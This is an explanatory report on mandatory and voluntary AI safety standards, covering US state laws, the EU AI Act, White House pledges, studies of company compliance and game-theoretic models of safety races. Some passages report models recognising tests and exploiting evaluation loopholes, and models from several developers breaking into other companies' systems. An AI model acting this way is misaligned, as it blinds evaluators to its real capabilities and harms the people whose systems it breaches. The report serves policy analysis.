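# Mandatory versus voluntary adoption of AI safety standards by large firms

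## What is an AI safety standard, and what makes one mandatory?

An AI safety standard is a stated requirement for how a firm tests, secures, monitors or reports on its AI systems. Large AI firms have promised to follow some standards without any law requiring them to make the promise, and these promises are called voluntary commitments. Other standards are mandates, which means the law requires the firms it covers to meet them and sets a penalty for failing. Standards for the most capable models mostly began as voluntary ones. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, described most risk management in the field as still voluntary, with a few jurisdictions starting to turn some practices into law.

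Governments held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. At the next one, in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and a month later the European Union enacted its AI Act. California's legislature passed a demanding bill, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and signed a lighter one, SB 53, a year later. New York and Illinois followed with their own laws, while the federal government kept to voluntary measures, most recently a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. These instruments are quite similar. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and pledges by the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes this to many of the same companies, academics and campaign groups having worked on all of them at about the same time.

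This section uses the example of a standard under which a developer tests, before releasing a model, whether it can help someone carry out a cyberattack. Testers might ask the model to find a flaw in a piece of software and write code that exploits it, then compare its success with a threshold set in advance. CSIS recounts that in April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems on its own. A complete standard would specify which models the developer must test, how to test them, which results trigger which actions, and who is told. Drafters often leave one or more of these details vague.

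Nothing in the test itself makes it mandatory. The same page of instructions could sit in a staff handbook or in a statute.

### From internal policy to prescriptive rule

The weakest obligation is an internal policy. A security team runs the cyber test because company rules require it. Nobody outside the company has to know the policy exists, and management can drop it without telling anyone.

A public pledge exposes a firm more than an internal policy does, because journalists, customers and staff can compare its conduct with its words. Twenty companies signed the Seoul commitments, which centre on safety frameworks, the plans each firm publishes for finding and limiting severe risks from its models. Under the White House Accord, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised controls that cover cybersecurity and other dangers. The Accord creates no federal requirement,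 imposes no penalty and assigns no agency to supervise it, according to the National Law Review, though President Trump called it "morally binding". A pledge can remain voluntary even when a government is the other party. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, has voluntary agreements with five large developers to evaluate their models before release.

Outside bodies write technical standards, but each firm decides whether to adopt them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes an AI Risk Management Framework, which groups a firm's work on risk under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, sets requirements for an AI management system, and a firm can pay an outside body to certify that it meets them. The certificate shows that the firm has a working system of policies, responsibilities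 and reviews, but not how any particular model performed on a cyber test. Laws can refer to such standards without requiring firms to adopt them. California's SB 53 (full text in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires the largest developers to describe how they approach incorporating national and international standards, but it names none that they must adopt.

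Some voluntary codes help a firm show that it obeys a law. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report incidents and keep the model secure. The wording is broad, and a firm would struggle to tell from it how many cyber tests are enough. The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models supplies the detail. CSIS correctly calls the Code voluntary, but the Act is mandatory, so a provider that doesn't sign the Code must still show in some other way that it meets these duties. The Code therefore carries much more weight than a pledge.

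Enforced self-regulation goes further. The firm writes its own plan, and the law requires it to follow that plan. This is the central idea in the American state laws. SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in the law firm Davis Polk's summary, requires large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" theirs. Suppose a developer writes in its framework that it will run the cyber test on every new model and add certain safeguards above a certain score. The law then requires it to do both, but the duty is only as demanding as the developer chose to make it. The developer picked the score, and SB 53 lets it pick a laxer one later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

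SB 53 could also make federal guidance legally binding on a firm even when no federal law requires the firm to follow it. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal guidance document on incident reporting as an acceptable substitute for the state's own reporting rules. A developer that declares it will use the substitute and then fails to meet it has broken state law.

Illinois's SB 315 keeps the firm-written plan and adds an annual audit of the firm's safety controls by an outside body. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a significant step beyond California and New York. It's debatable whether the audit creates a different level of obligation. The firm still largely determines the content of the duties it is audited against, which suggests that the audit doesn't, but an annual check makes those duties harder to neglect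 unnoticed.

The strongest form of mandate is a prescriptive rule, in which the law or a regulator decides the content, such as which cyber test a model must take and the score above which it cannot be released. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes how makers of AI-based medical devices must demonstrate safety and efficacy to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to win approval, and how the agency can later order recalls or withdraw its authorisation. More than 1,250 such devices had authorisation by early 2025. Most are narrow systems, a majority of them for radiology, whose performance the agency's reviewers can still assess. The example therefore shows that a prescriptive rule is possible for some AI, but not that it would work for a general-purpose model.

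No American law treats frontier models this way. SB 1047 would have imposed duties on developers concerning full model shutdown, and CSIS found no such provision in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. After Mythos, the White House briefly considered something close to the FDA's approach. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order that would allow the release of models with serious security implications only after a process had proved them safe. The order issued in June 2026 instead set up a voluntary arrangement for giving the government early access to models.

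This ordering ranks standards by how little choice a firm has about following them, not by how demanding they are. A careful developer's internal cyber test may well be harder than anything a legislature would write into law, and a statute can require very little of firms.

### What a mandate can require

Mandates also differ in what they require. A process mandate requires the firm to take certain steps, such as running the cyber test or having someone senior review the results before release. A disclosure mandate requires it to share information, such as by publishing a summary of the results or reporting an incident to a state office. An outcome mandate sets a result and holds the firm responsible for missing it, however careful the firm was. For example, it might require that no released model be able to break into a given class of system.

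Current frontier AI laws mostly regulate process and disclosure. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's note, groups the laws of California and New York with parts of the EU AI Act as regimes that generally require developers to assess their risks and disclose how they manage them. Illinois adds outside verification, which is also a process requirement. California's SB 53 penalizes a large developer for failing to publish or transmit a required document, making a misleading statement about its risks or its compliance, failing to report an incident, or failing to comply with its own framework, but not for causing harm. If a model contributed to a disaster after its developer had followed the framework and filed every report on time, the disaster itself would not put the developer in violation of SB 53, although its duties under other laws would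 still apply. The EU Act's duty to mitigate risk is closer to an outcome requirement, but its broad wording leaves open how much risk may remain.

Legislators had reasons to avoid outcome-based rules. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank report on the three state laws, defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. The National Law Review makes a similar case for requiring effective controls and independent tests rather than specifying how to build a model. The outcomes legislators fear most are also rare. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by reference to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. In almost every year, a regulator who judged firms only by incidents of that size would have no evidence to use.

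The cost of this choice is that a firm can meet every requirement while its models stay dangerous.

### Signing, publishing, following and reducing harm

When people say a firm has "adopted" a safety standard, they may mean that it has signed a pledge, published a plan, followed that plan, or made harm less likely through its conduct. Only the third is compliance, which means doing what the standard requires. Evidence that a firm has done one of these is weak evidence that it has done the next.

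Twenty companies signed the Seoul commitments, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 that published or updated safety frameworks during 2025. Neither number is much evidence of whether any of those companies ran the tests in its plan on its next model. In the findings of SB 53, California's legislature credits the major developers with having already made published frameworks an industry practice, but complains that not all developers report in a consistent and sufficient way. The law treats failing to publish a framework and failing to follow it as separate violations.

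Outsiders have a much harder time seeing whether a firm follows its plan, because the work happens inside the company. They read the cyber test's results in a document the developer wrote. The White House Accord calls for outside auditors but doesn't require companies to publish the findings, so the public may have to take the companies' word for it, as the National Law Review observes. SB 53 forbids large developers to mislead anyone about their compliance, which gives their statements some legal weight, but someone still has to discover any false statement.

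Even perfect compliance may not reduce harm. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. Rost adds that full access to a model's internal parameters and training logs doesn't solve this. A developer could therefore run its cyber test exactly as its framework describes, get a reassuring score because the model recognised the test, and release the model. Nor does a year without a disaster show that developers complied, since it may reflect luck or models that were never capable of causing one.

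From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly anonymised summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, which will provide some official data more closely tied to harm. Three of the four kinds of incident in the law's definition require that harm has already occurred, so these summaries may be nearly empty for years, and an empty summary will be hard to interpret.

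### Legal status in December 2026

A mandate also has to identify the firms it binds. The state laws apply to frontier developers, which are firms that train AI models using more computation than a threshold set by law. This computation is counted in FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation by a computer. The heaviest duties fall on frontier developers whose revenue is also above a certain level. A coverage threshold is any level of revenue, staff, computing power or another measure above which a rule applies. It gives firms a reason to cluster just below it, which economists call bunching.

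Lawyers disagree about how well the state laws fit together. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as substantially harmonised and, in effect, a national compliance standard, since developers will operate in those states anyway. Levi and colleagues see the Illinois law as an addition to an emerging patchwork. The dates are also confusing, especially for New York, where the governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended, final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

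Congress could change all of this through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, but so far no federal law does. Broadband Breakfast's news report *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (29 November 2026) lists the main federal attempts of the past year as an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute. Several bipartisan bills would create federal mandates, including independent audits and evaluations before release, but Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, notes that none has become law.

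| Instrument | Legal status in December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary commitment, signed 29 September 2026; not legally binding | National Law Review |
| EU AI Act | Binding law, enacted June 2024 | CSIS |
| EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models | Voluntary code that supports the AI Act | CSIS |
| California SB 53 | Binding law, in force since January 2026 | Tam |
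| New York RAISE Act | Enacted; in force from 1 January 2027 | Davis Polk |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; in force from 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Davis Wright Tremaine |

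## How well do large firms keep voluntary safety commitments?

In July 2023 the White House announced that seven AI companies had made eight voluntary commitments on product safety, system security and public trust. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The government set up no way to check compliance, so outsiders have had to judge it mostly from what the companies publish. The most thorough assessment found public evidence that the average company had kept about half of its commitments. The true figure could be higher or lower, because a company can keep a promise without telling anyone or write about a promise it isn't keeping.

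### The White House commitments of 2023

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 signatories on what the companies had made public by the end of 2024. The three-page commitments don't say what would count as keeping them, so the researchers turned phrases from the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earns one point for each yes.

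| Commitment | What the companies promised, in brief | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour, using staff and outsiders | 3 | 35% |
| Information sharing | Tell governments and other companies about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Model weight security | Protect unreleased models from theft | 3 | 17% |
| Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 2 | 34% |
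| Provenance | Mark audio and images that AI has made | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish capabilities, limits and safety tests | 7 | 64% |
| Societal risk research | Study harms such as bias, and protect privacy and children | 4 | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Support work on problems such as climate change and cancer | 3 | 35% |

The promise to empower trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with abuse of a company's products, shows how the scoring works. The White House text says only that companies commit "generally" to doing this. Wang and colleagues gave a company the point if it publicly identified such a team and its documents indicated that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. They collected each company's technical reports, blog posts and policies, and ran an automated search for anything they had missed. Two of them then scored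 every company separately and recorded a source and a quotation for each decision. Google and Inflection earned the point because they had built trust and safety assessments into the steps before a model's launch. Amazon scored zero because it described training its employees on fairness and privacy but not empowering the team. Anthropic also scored zero, even though it says that accelerating safety work is a company-wide goal.

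Anthropic's score of zero suggests how literally the researchers applied the scoring criteria. The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions (about 76%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments. The researchers also gave credit for any constructive step, even if a firm's other conduct worked against the commitment. Meta earned the point for protecting children by partnering with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting child sexual exploitation.

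OpenAI came top, with 25 of the 30 points (83%). Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%, and Apple came last with 13%.

The average score across all 16 companies is 52% in the abstract Wang and colleagues published with the conference paper and 53% in the version on the preprint server. They don't explain the difference, but it probably comes mostly from Palantir's score. In the written results, Palantir satisfies 11 indicators and scores zero on model weights. In the detailed grid of scores, it satisfies 14, including all three on model weights. Scale AI also has one more point in the grid than in the text. The scores average 52.5% in the text and 53.3% in the grid. The difference in Palantir's scores is also why the paper contains two averages for model weights, 17% and 23%. The lower one fits the paper's list of 11 companies that scored zero on model weights, which includes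 Palantir.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest on protecting them, with two points out of three. Eleven companies, including Meta, Nvidia, Cohere and IBM, scored zero. This is the study's most alarming result, but it's weak evidence of how well companies protect their weights, because they have good reasons not to describe their security in public. Wang and colleagues accept that complete openness could undermine security, but they point out that each of the three indicators was publicly met by at least one company, which suggests that the others could disclose more.

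Promises that don't apply to a company also distort the scores. Eight of the companies make no audio or image models and automatically received full marks for provenance. Leaving out those 32 points would lower the overall average to about 50%. On model weights, the scoring can instead make the average too low. Wang and colleagues note that some signatories largely don't develop models. A company with few weights to protect still gets zero if it doesn't describe how it protects them. The overall average is therefore a rough guide at best, and the differences between companies are more informative.

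### Did earlier signatories do better?

The seven companies that signed voluntary safety commitments in July 2023 scored much higher on average (69.0%) than the eight that signed in September (44.6%). Apple had only about five months between signing and the cut-off for evidence, which may explain part of its low score. The September group had more than 15 months, so that explanation doesn't apply to it.

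Wang and colleagues also found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced models, averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other companies. This is nearly the same finding, because the six members are the July 2023 signatories without Inflection. Inflection signed on the first day and scored 37%, below the September average. So the kind of company seems to matter more than when it signed.

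It is hard to credit the commitments themselves with the high scores, because nobody scored the companies before they signed. Wang and colleagues guess that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. A developer that was red-teaming its models before July 2023 and carried on afterwards would score well without having changed anything. The researchers suggest that future signatories publish a report six months after signing, partly so that outsiders can see what the companies changed.

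### The Seoul commitments

Each signatory of the Seoul commitments promised to publish a safety framework, which is much easier to check. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that 12 companies had done so. The researchers work at SaferAI, a group that assesses how AI companies manage risk. They name six signatories that had not: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung Electronics also signed but appear in neither group. On this count, 12 of the 20 signatories, or 60%, kept the simplest part of the promise.

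SaferAI then scored the contents of the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, which its researchers adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria are grouped under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. On each criterion, a framework scores from 0%, if it doesn't mention the subject, to 100%, if it covers the subject to the highest standard. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than discretionary ones ("we may consider").

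The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, came third with 24%, but that result deserves some caution because SaferAI had helped write its framework.

These scores are low partly because the benchmark is demanding. Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational and say that low scores may be natural in a field this young. However, they also find that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best provision that any of the 12 already has on each criterion. The gap is widest in governance, where this approach would give 75% and the median company scores 20%. Appointing a risk officer or involving internal auditors doesn't require a scientific breakthrough, yet seven of the 12 frameworks score zero on internal audit.

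A framework score measures how much a company has promised, not whether it complies, but the two are related because nobody can tell whether a company has broken a vague promise. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it will accept, and many of their thresholds use words such as "severe" without defining them. If a framework says that the company "may consider" pausing development when a model becomes dangerous, the company complies whether it pauses or not.

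Some voluntary commitments are specific enough that a company can clearly break them. xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. xAI's draft framework had also set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which Grok 4 exceeded on cyber evaluations. The final version, from August 2025, left the thresholds out. Stelling and colleagues can't tell from public documents how often companies quietly weaken their commitments like this, because most frameworks have no change log that would let outsiders distinguish a sensible revision from a weakened commitment.

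### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than frameworks, with 37 indicators that range from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published this fourth edition in July 2026. Its staff collected public material on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, and five of the companies also answered a survey. Seven outside experts then graded each company from A to F in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades.

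Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek got lower grades than in the previous edition, and only Meta got a higher one. Part of the decline could be due to the institute adding indicators on safety incidents and military use.

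The index isn't a test of compliance either. The Seoul commitments are one of 37 indicators, and companies also get credit for answering the institute's own survey and endorsing a public statement on superintelligence. Each expert decided how much weight to give each piece of evidence, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't reconstruct how a company got its grade.

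The Future of Life Institute's index is more useful as a record of how promises change over time. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if a model became too dangerous. Over the same period, most of them, along with xAI, published fuller frameworks, so a growing number of frameworks isn't necessarily progress. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the index as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement. That reading is fair for the pause pledges, but the grades alone wouldn't support it because the indicators changed.

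Mistral and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, were both on SaferAI's list of Seoul signatories without a framework. In July 2026, more than two years after they made the Seoul promise, the institute was still recommending in its index that each of them publish one.

| Company | Kept White House commitments, on public evidence (Wang and colleagues) | Content of safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall grade (Future of Life Institute) |
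|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | No framework | F |

The three assessments rank the companies in a fairly similar order but give them very different scores. The difference in scores is expected, since a company could keep every commitment in a framework that requires little. The similar order is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three teams relied heavily on documents the companies wrote, and a company that writes well about safety would do well in each assessment.

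### Adoption of NIST and ISO standards

All of these scores are for companies that develop AI or sell software built on it. They are of very little use for judging firms that buy their models, such as banks and retailers. None of the three assessments includes a count of how many such firms follow NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

The closest evidence comes from one of Wang and colleagues' indicators. The White House signatories promised to join a forum where they could develop and adopt shared standards, and the commitment names NIST's framework as an example. All 16 companies earned this point, one of only two that every company earned, by belonging to a consortium that NIST had set up through the US AI Safety Institute. Joining a consortium involves much less than using the framework, so a large firm that says it "aligns with" NIST may mean only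 that it is a member.

### Do the scores measure conduct or only disclosure?

These studies measure what companies disclose, not how they behave. A company could run an excellent programme for catching insiders who try to steal model weights, but Wang and colleagues would give it a zero if it never mentioned the programme in public. They acknowledge this limitation but argue that it is reasonable to judge companies on what they disclose, because the commitments were public and high-profile and the companies claim to support transparency.

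Of the eight White House commitments, only the one on public reporting is itself a promise to disclose information. The average score on it is 64%, the second highest of the eight, but companies reported some kinds of information far more often than others. All 16 reported what their models can do, which they'd want to do anyway to attract customers. Only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) reported safety evaluations, and only five reported the results of adversarial testing. Companies need to disclose evaluations of dangerous capabilities only so far as it is responsible to do so, which might justify withholding the details of a bioweapons test but doesn't seem to justify publishing no safety evaluations at all.

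The same reply applies to the Seoul commitments. The promise was to publish a framework, so Mistral and the five other companies without one can't say they kept it privately. xAI's missing model card is a breach for the same reason. These cases are fewer, but they are much firmer evidence than the headline averages.

For the other seven White House commitments, the objection mostly holds. A score of 35% on red-teaming means that the researchers found public evidence for about a third of what they looked for. The companies could have done a good deal more of the red-teaming they promised than that.

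Actual compliance could also be lower than Wang and colleagues' scores suggest, because they used only what companies disclosed about themselves. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, a news report from one year after the first signatures, cites a Washington Post article in which a whistleblower described OpenAI rushing its internal testing of GPT-4o through in a week. "We basically failed at the process," the whistleblower said. By design, an account like this couldn't affect the scores, and OpenAI received full marks for red-teaming.

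Whether a firm has kept a commitment can depend on how assessors read its vague wording, as with bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who has assessed AI companies' safety efforts, told Transformer that OpenAI's programme broke the commitment by excluding problems with its models. Using evidence up to December 2024, Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks on third-party reporting. OpenAI may have widened its programme between the two assessments, or the assessments may have used different standards. Stein-Perlman thought that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments but often implemented them weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta had bounties that met the wording but didn't cover jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

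Judging companies by their documents therefore produces errors in both directions, and reading the documents more carefully won't remove them. Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders can't tell a company with good practices and sparse documents from one with impressive documents and poor follow-through unless someone independent checks inside the company.

### The White House Accord of September 2026

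The 2023 commitments had no provision for such a check. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence does, at least on paper. According to the National Law Review, it describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors the capabilities of its models, and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. This covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and the possibility that a model hacks into systems.
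2. An internal team checks whether those controls work and whether the company is fixing the problems it finds.
3. An external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports of the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure that the company deals with the problems in them.

Banks and listed companies already organise their risk management in a similar way. The arrangement is a clear improvement on 2023, because an auditor could ask for and test the insider-threat programme, which Wang and colleagues couldn't see.

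The value of the audits will depend on details that the one-page document omits. It sets no auditor qualifications, independence rules or testing method. Each company can choose and pay its own auditor. The document also doesn't specify what a board committee must do if the auditor finds a serious problem, such as a model failing its cyber test a week before a profitable launch. The Accord carries no penalties, though a broken public promise can sometimes lead to legal action on other grounds. *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) reported questions about enforcement on the day of the signing. The signatories seem to have expected some of this criticism, since the text accepts that it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law.

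Two months later the government followed up with dates, a step it had not built into the 2023 commitments. Members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December 2026, with SpaceX, which now owns xAI, attending in its place. According to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and each "will aim to" have its independent board committee meet to review compliance with the Accord.

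These promises are far easier to judge than "empowering" a team, because a company will either have hired an auditor by the new year or not. Outsiders may still struggle to find out, since the companies agreed to announce only their process for internal controls. The wording on the board committee is also softer than the rest, so a company whose committee first meets in March could say that it had aimed for January.

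Companies are to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, and the board committees are to meet by the day the standards take effect. In the first round, a committee that meets on schedule will be able to confirm that the controls exist, but an auditor will have had almost no time to test whether they work. The milestones CNA reported include no date for an auditor's first findings.

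## Why would a firm follow a standard that nobody enforces?

The White House Accord carries no penalty, so a signatory that hires its auditor by the end of December 2026 will do so for some other reason. A careless firm can lose money without breaking any law, because it pays for some of its own accidents and because customers, insurers and staff can leave. Some firms also hope that good behaviour will persuade legislators not to regulate them. These motives partly explain why developers do safety work that no law requires. They are much weaker when a firm can win a large market by moving faster than a careful rival.

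### What a careless firm loses

A developer whose model breaks into another company's systems has to investigate, make repairs and perhaps answer a lawsuit, and it may have to delay a product. OpenAI's AI broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed break-ins by their own models over the next two months, according to a list in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Such costs give a firm good reason to run a cyber test before release. But an accident that killed hundreds of people could bankrupt the developer and still leave most of the loss with the victims, so a firm that counts only its own losses will spend too little on preventing the worst accidents.

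Customers and insurers can also press a developer to follow a standard. A bank that builds a service on the developer's model can ask for cyber test results before it signs the contract, and an insurer can charge the developer more if it has none. They will press hardest about harms that would reach them, such as a leak of the bank's own records, but the bank has little reason to pay extra for a model that is less likely to help a stranger attack a hospital.

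Staff concerns and reputation can influence a firm's safety decisions even when nobody enforces a standard. KTVU reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026 over safety concerns raised by its own researchers. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest rewrite of Anthropic's safety framework as an employee, says he thinks a published framework works mainly because missing a public target is embarrassing. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stricter protections against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons, including filters that block dangerous requests and answers. The work needed help from many departments with other priorities, and Karnofsky believes the company would not have got as far without something like the policy. He is judging his own project, but his account is more believable because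 he is unsure that the result justified all the effort.

Embarrassment seems to be enough to make a company build expensive filters, but it's much less clear that it could make a company stop training models.

The hope of heading off regulation is probably the weakest of these motives for any single firm. If Congress decides not to regulate, careless firms benefit too, without having followed the standard. Voluntary practice can also make a law more likely. Anthropic (2026), in its announcement of the new version, counts it as a success that California, New York and the EU now require developers to write frameworks like its own, and Karnofsky observes that governments find it much easier to require what developers already do. A firm that wants no rules therefore has some reason not to show that rules are workable.

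### Two firms and a prize of 100

A simple game shows when private motives fail to make firms comply. Two firms compete for a market worth 100, which they split equally if both follow a safety standard or both skip it. If only one skips it, that firm moves faster and takes 70, leaving 30 for its rival. Complying costs a firm 10. Skipping carries an expected loss of 15 from accidents, lost customers and the other costs in the previous section that a careless firm bears itself. Each cell of the table gives firm A's payoff, then firm B's.

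| | B complies | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 40, 40 | 20, 55 |
| **A skips** | 55, 20 | 35, 35 |

If B complies, A gets 55 by skipping and 40 by complying. If B skips, A gets 35 by skipping and 20 by complying. A therefore skips regardless of what it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. Both end up with 35, although each would get 40 if both complied. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even if neither firm is reckless or mistaken.

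The gain from skipping is 15 in either case. The firm wins 20 more of the market and saves the 10 that safety costs, but it loses 15 in expected accidents and lost business:

20 + 10 − 15 = 15

A remedy has to cancel that gain of 15. If the expected penalty plus any further reputational loss equals 15, the firm is indifferent, and if the total is higher, the firm does better by complying. The 15 could come from any combination of sources, such as an expected fine of 10 from a regulator and a customer boycott that costs the firm 5. The gain would also disappear without any penalty if the expected private loss rose from 15 to 30, or if speed brought a smaller advantage, so that the careless firm took only 55 of the market instead of 70.

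These numbers cover only the two firms. If skipping also put an expected loss of 100 on the public, the table and both firms' decisions would stay the same.

### Can anyone see a firm skipping?

The less likely a firm is to be caught skipping the standard, the larger the penalty needed to deter it. If outsiders always notice, a loss of 15 is enough. If they notice half the time, the loss has to be 30, and if they notice one time in ten, it has to be 150, which is more than the whole market is worth. If the most a firm can lose is the 70 it took from its careful rival, no penalty works unless the chance of detection is at least 21%.

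Reputational pressure depends on visibility even more than fines do, because customers usually have only the news to go on, while a regulator may have inspectors. According to KTVU, Google disclosed in September 2026, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, that its Gemini model had hacked into three companies in May. Anthropic found its own three break-ins by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs. A company that looked less carefully would have had less to disclose, so the chance of detection depends partly on the firm whose reputation is at risk.

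Firms may also comply because they compete more than once. Suppose each firm complies until the other skips, and then skips for good. A firm that skips first gains 15 once, by getting 55 instead of 40, and loses 5 in every later round, by getting 35 instead of 40. It has no reason to skip if it values each round at 75% or more of the one before. This works without a regulator, but each firm must be able to see whether the other complied, and there must be many later rounds. A firm that thinks the current round might decide the whole market has little reason to worry that its rival will skip later.

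### Races to a single prize

Many people in AI think of the competition as a race, and researchers have built formal models of it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. Winning safely is worth 1, and seeing another team win safely is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. Enmity is 0 if the teams don't mind who wins, and 1 if a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

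Suppose n teams are competing and none of them knows how capable it or any other team is. μ measures how much skill counts compared with cutting corners, and e measures how much the teams dislike each other's success. Each team wins with probability 1/n. If a team cuts its safety level s by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than a rival's win. The cut also adds the same tiny amount of disaster risk in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en), so every team chooses that safety level, or complete safety if μ is at least en. Teams are therefore less careful when there are more of them, when they dislike each other's success more, and when skill counts for less.

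The probability of disaster also depends on what the teams know about each other. Setting μ = 1 in the formulas gives the following probabilities. This value is only illustrative, so the comparisons between cells are useful, but the percentages aren't forecasts.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
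| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that ignorance about capabilities is safest. This is consistent with the two-firm game, where firms behave better if they can watch each other, because the information is different. A firm that sees whether its rival is careful can reward or punish it, whereas a firm that sees a rival just behind hurries. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e, so a leader that is far ahead can be completely safe, and one that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions.

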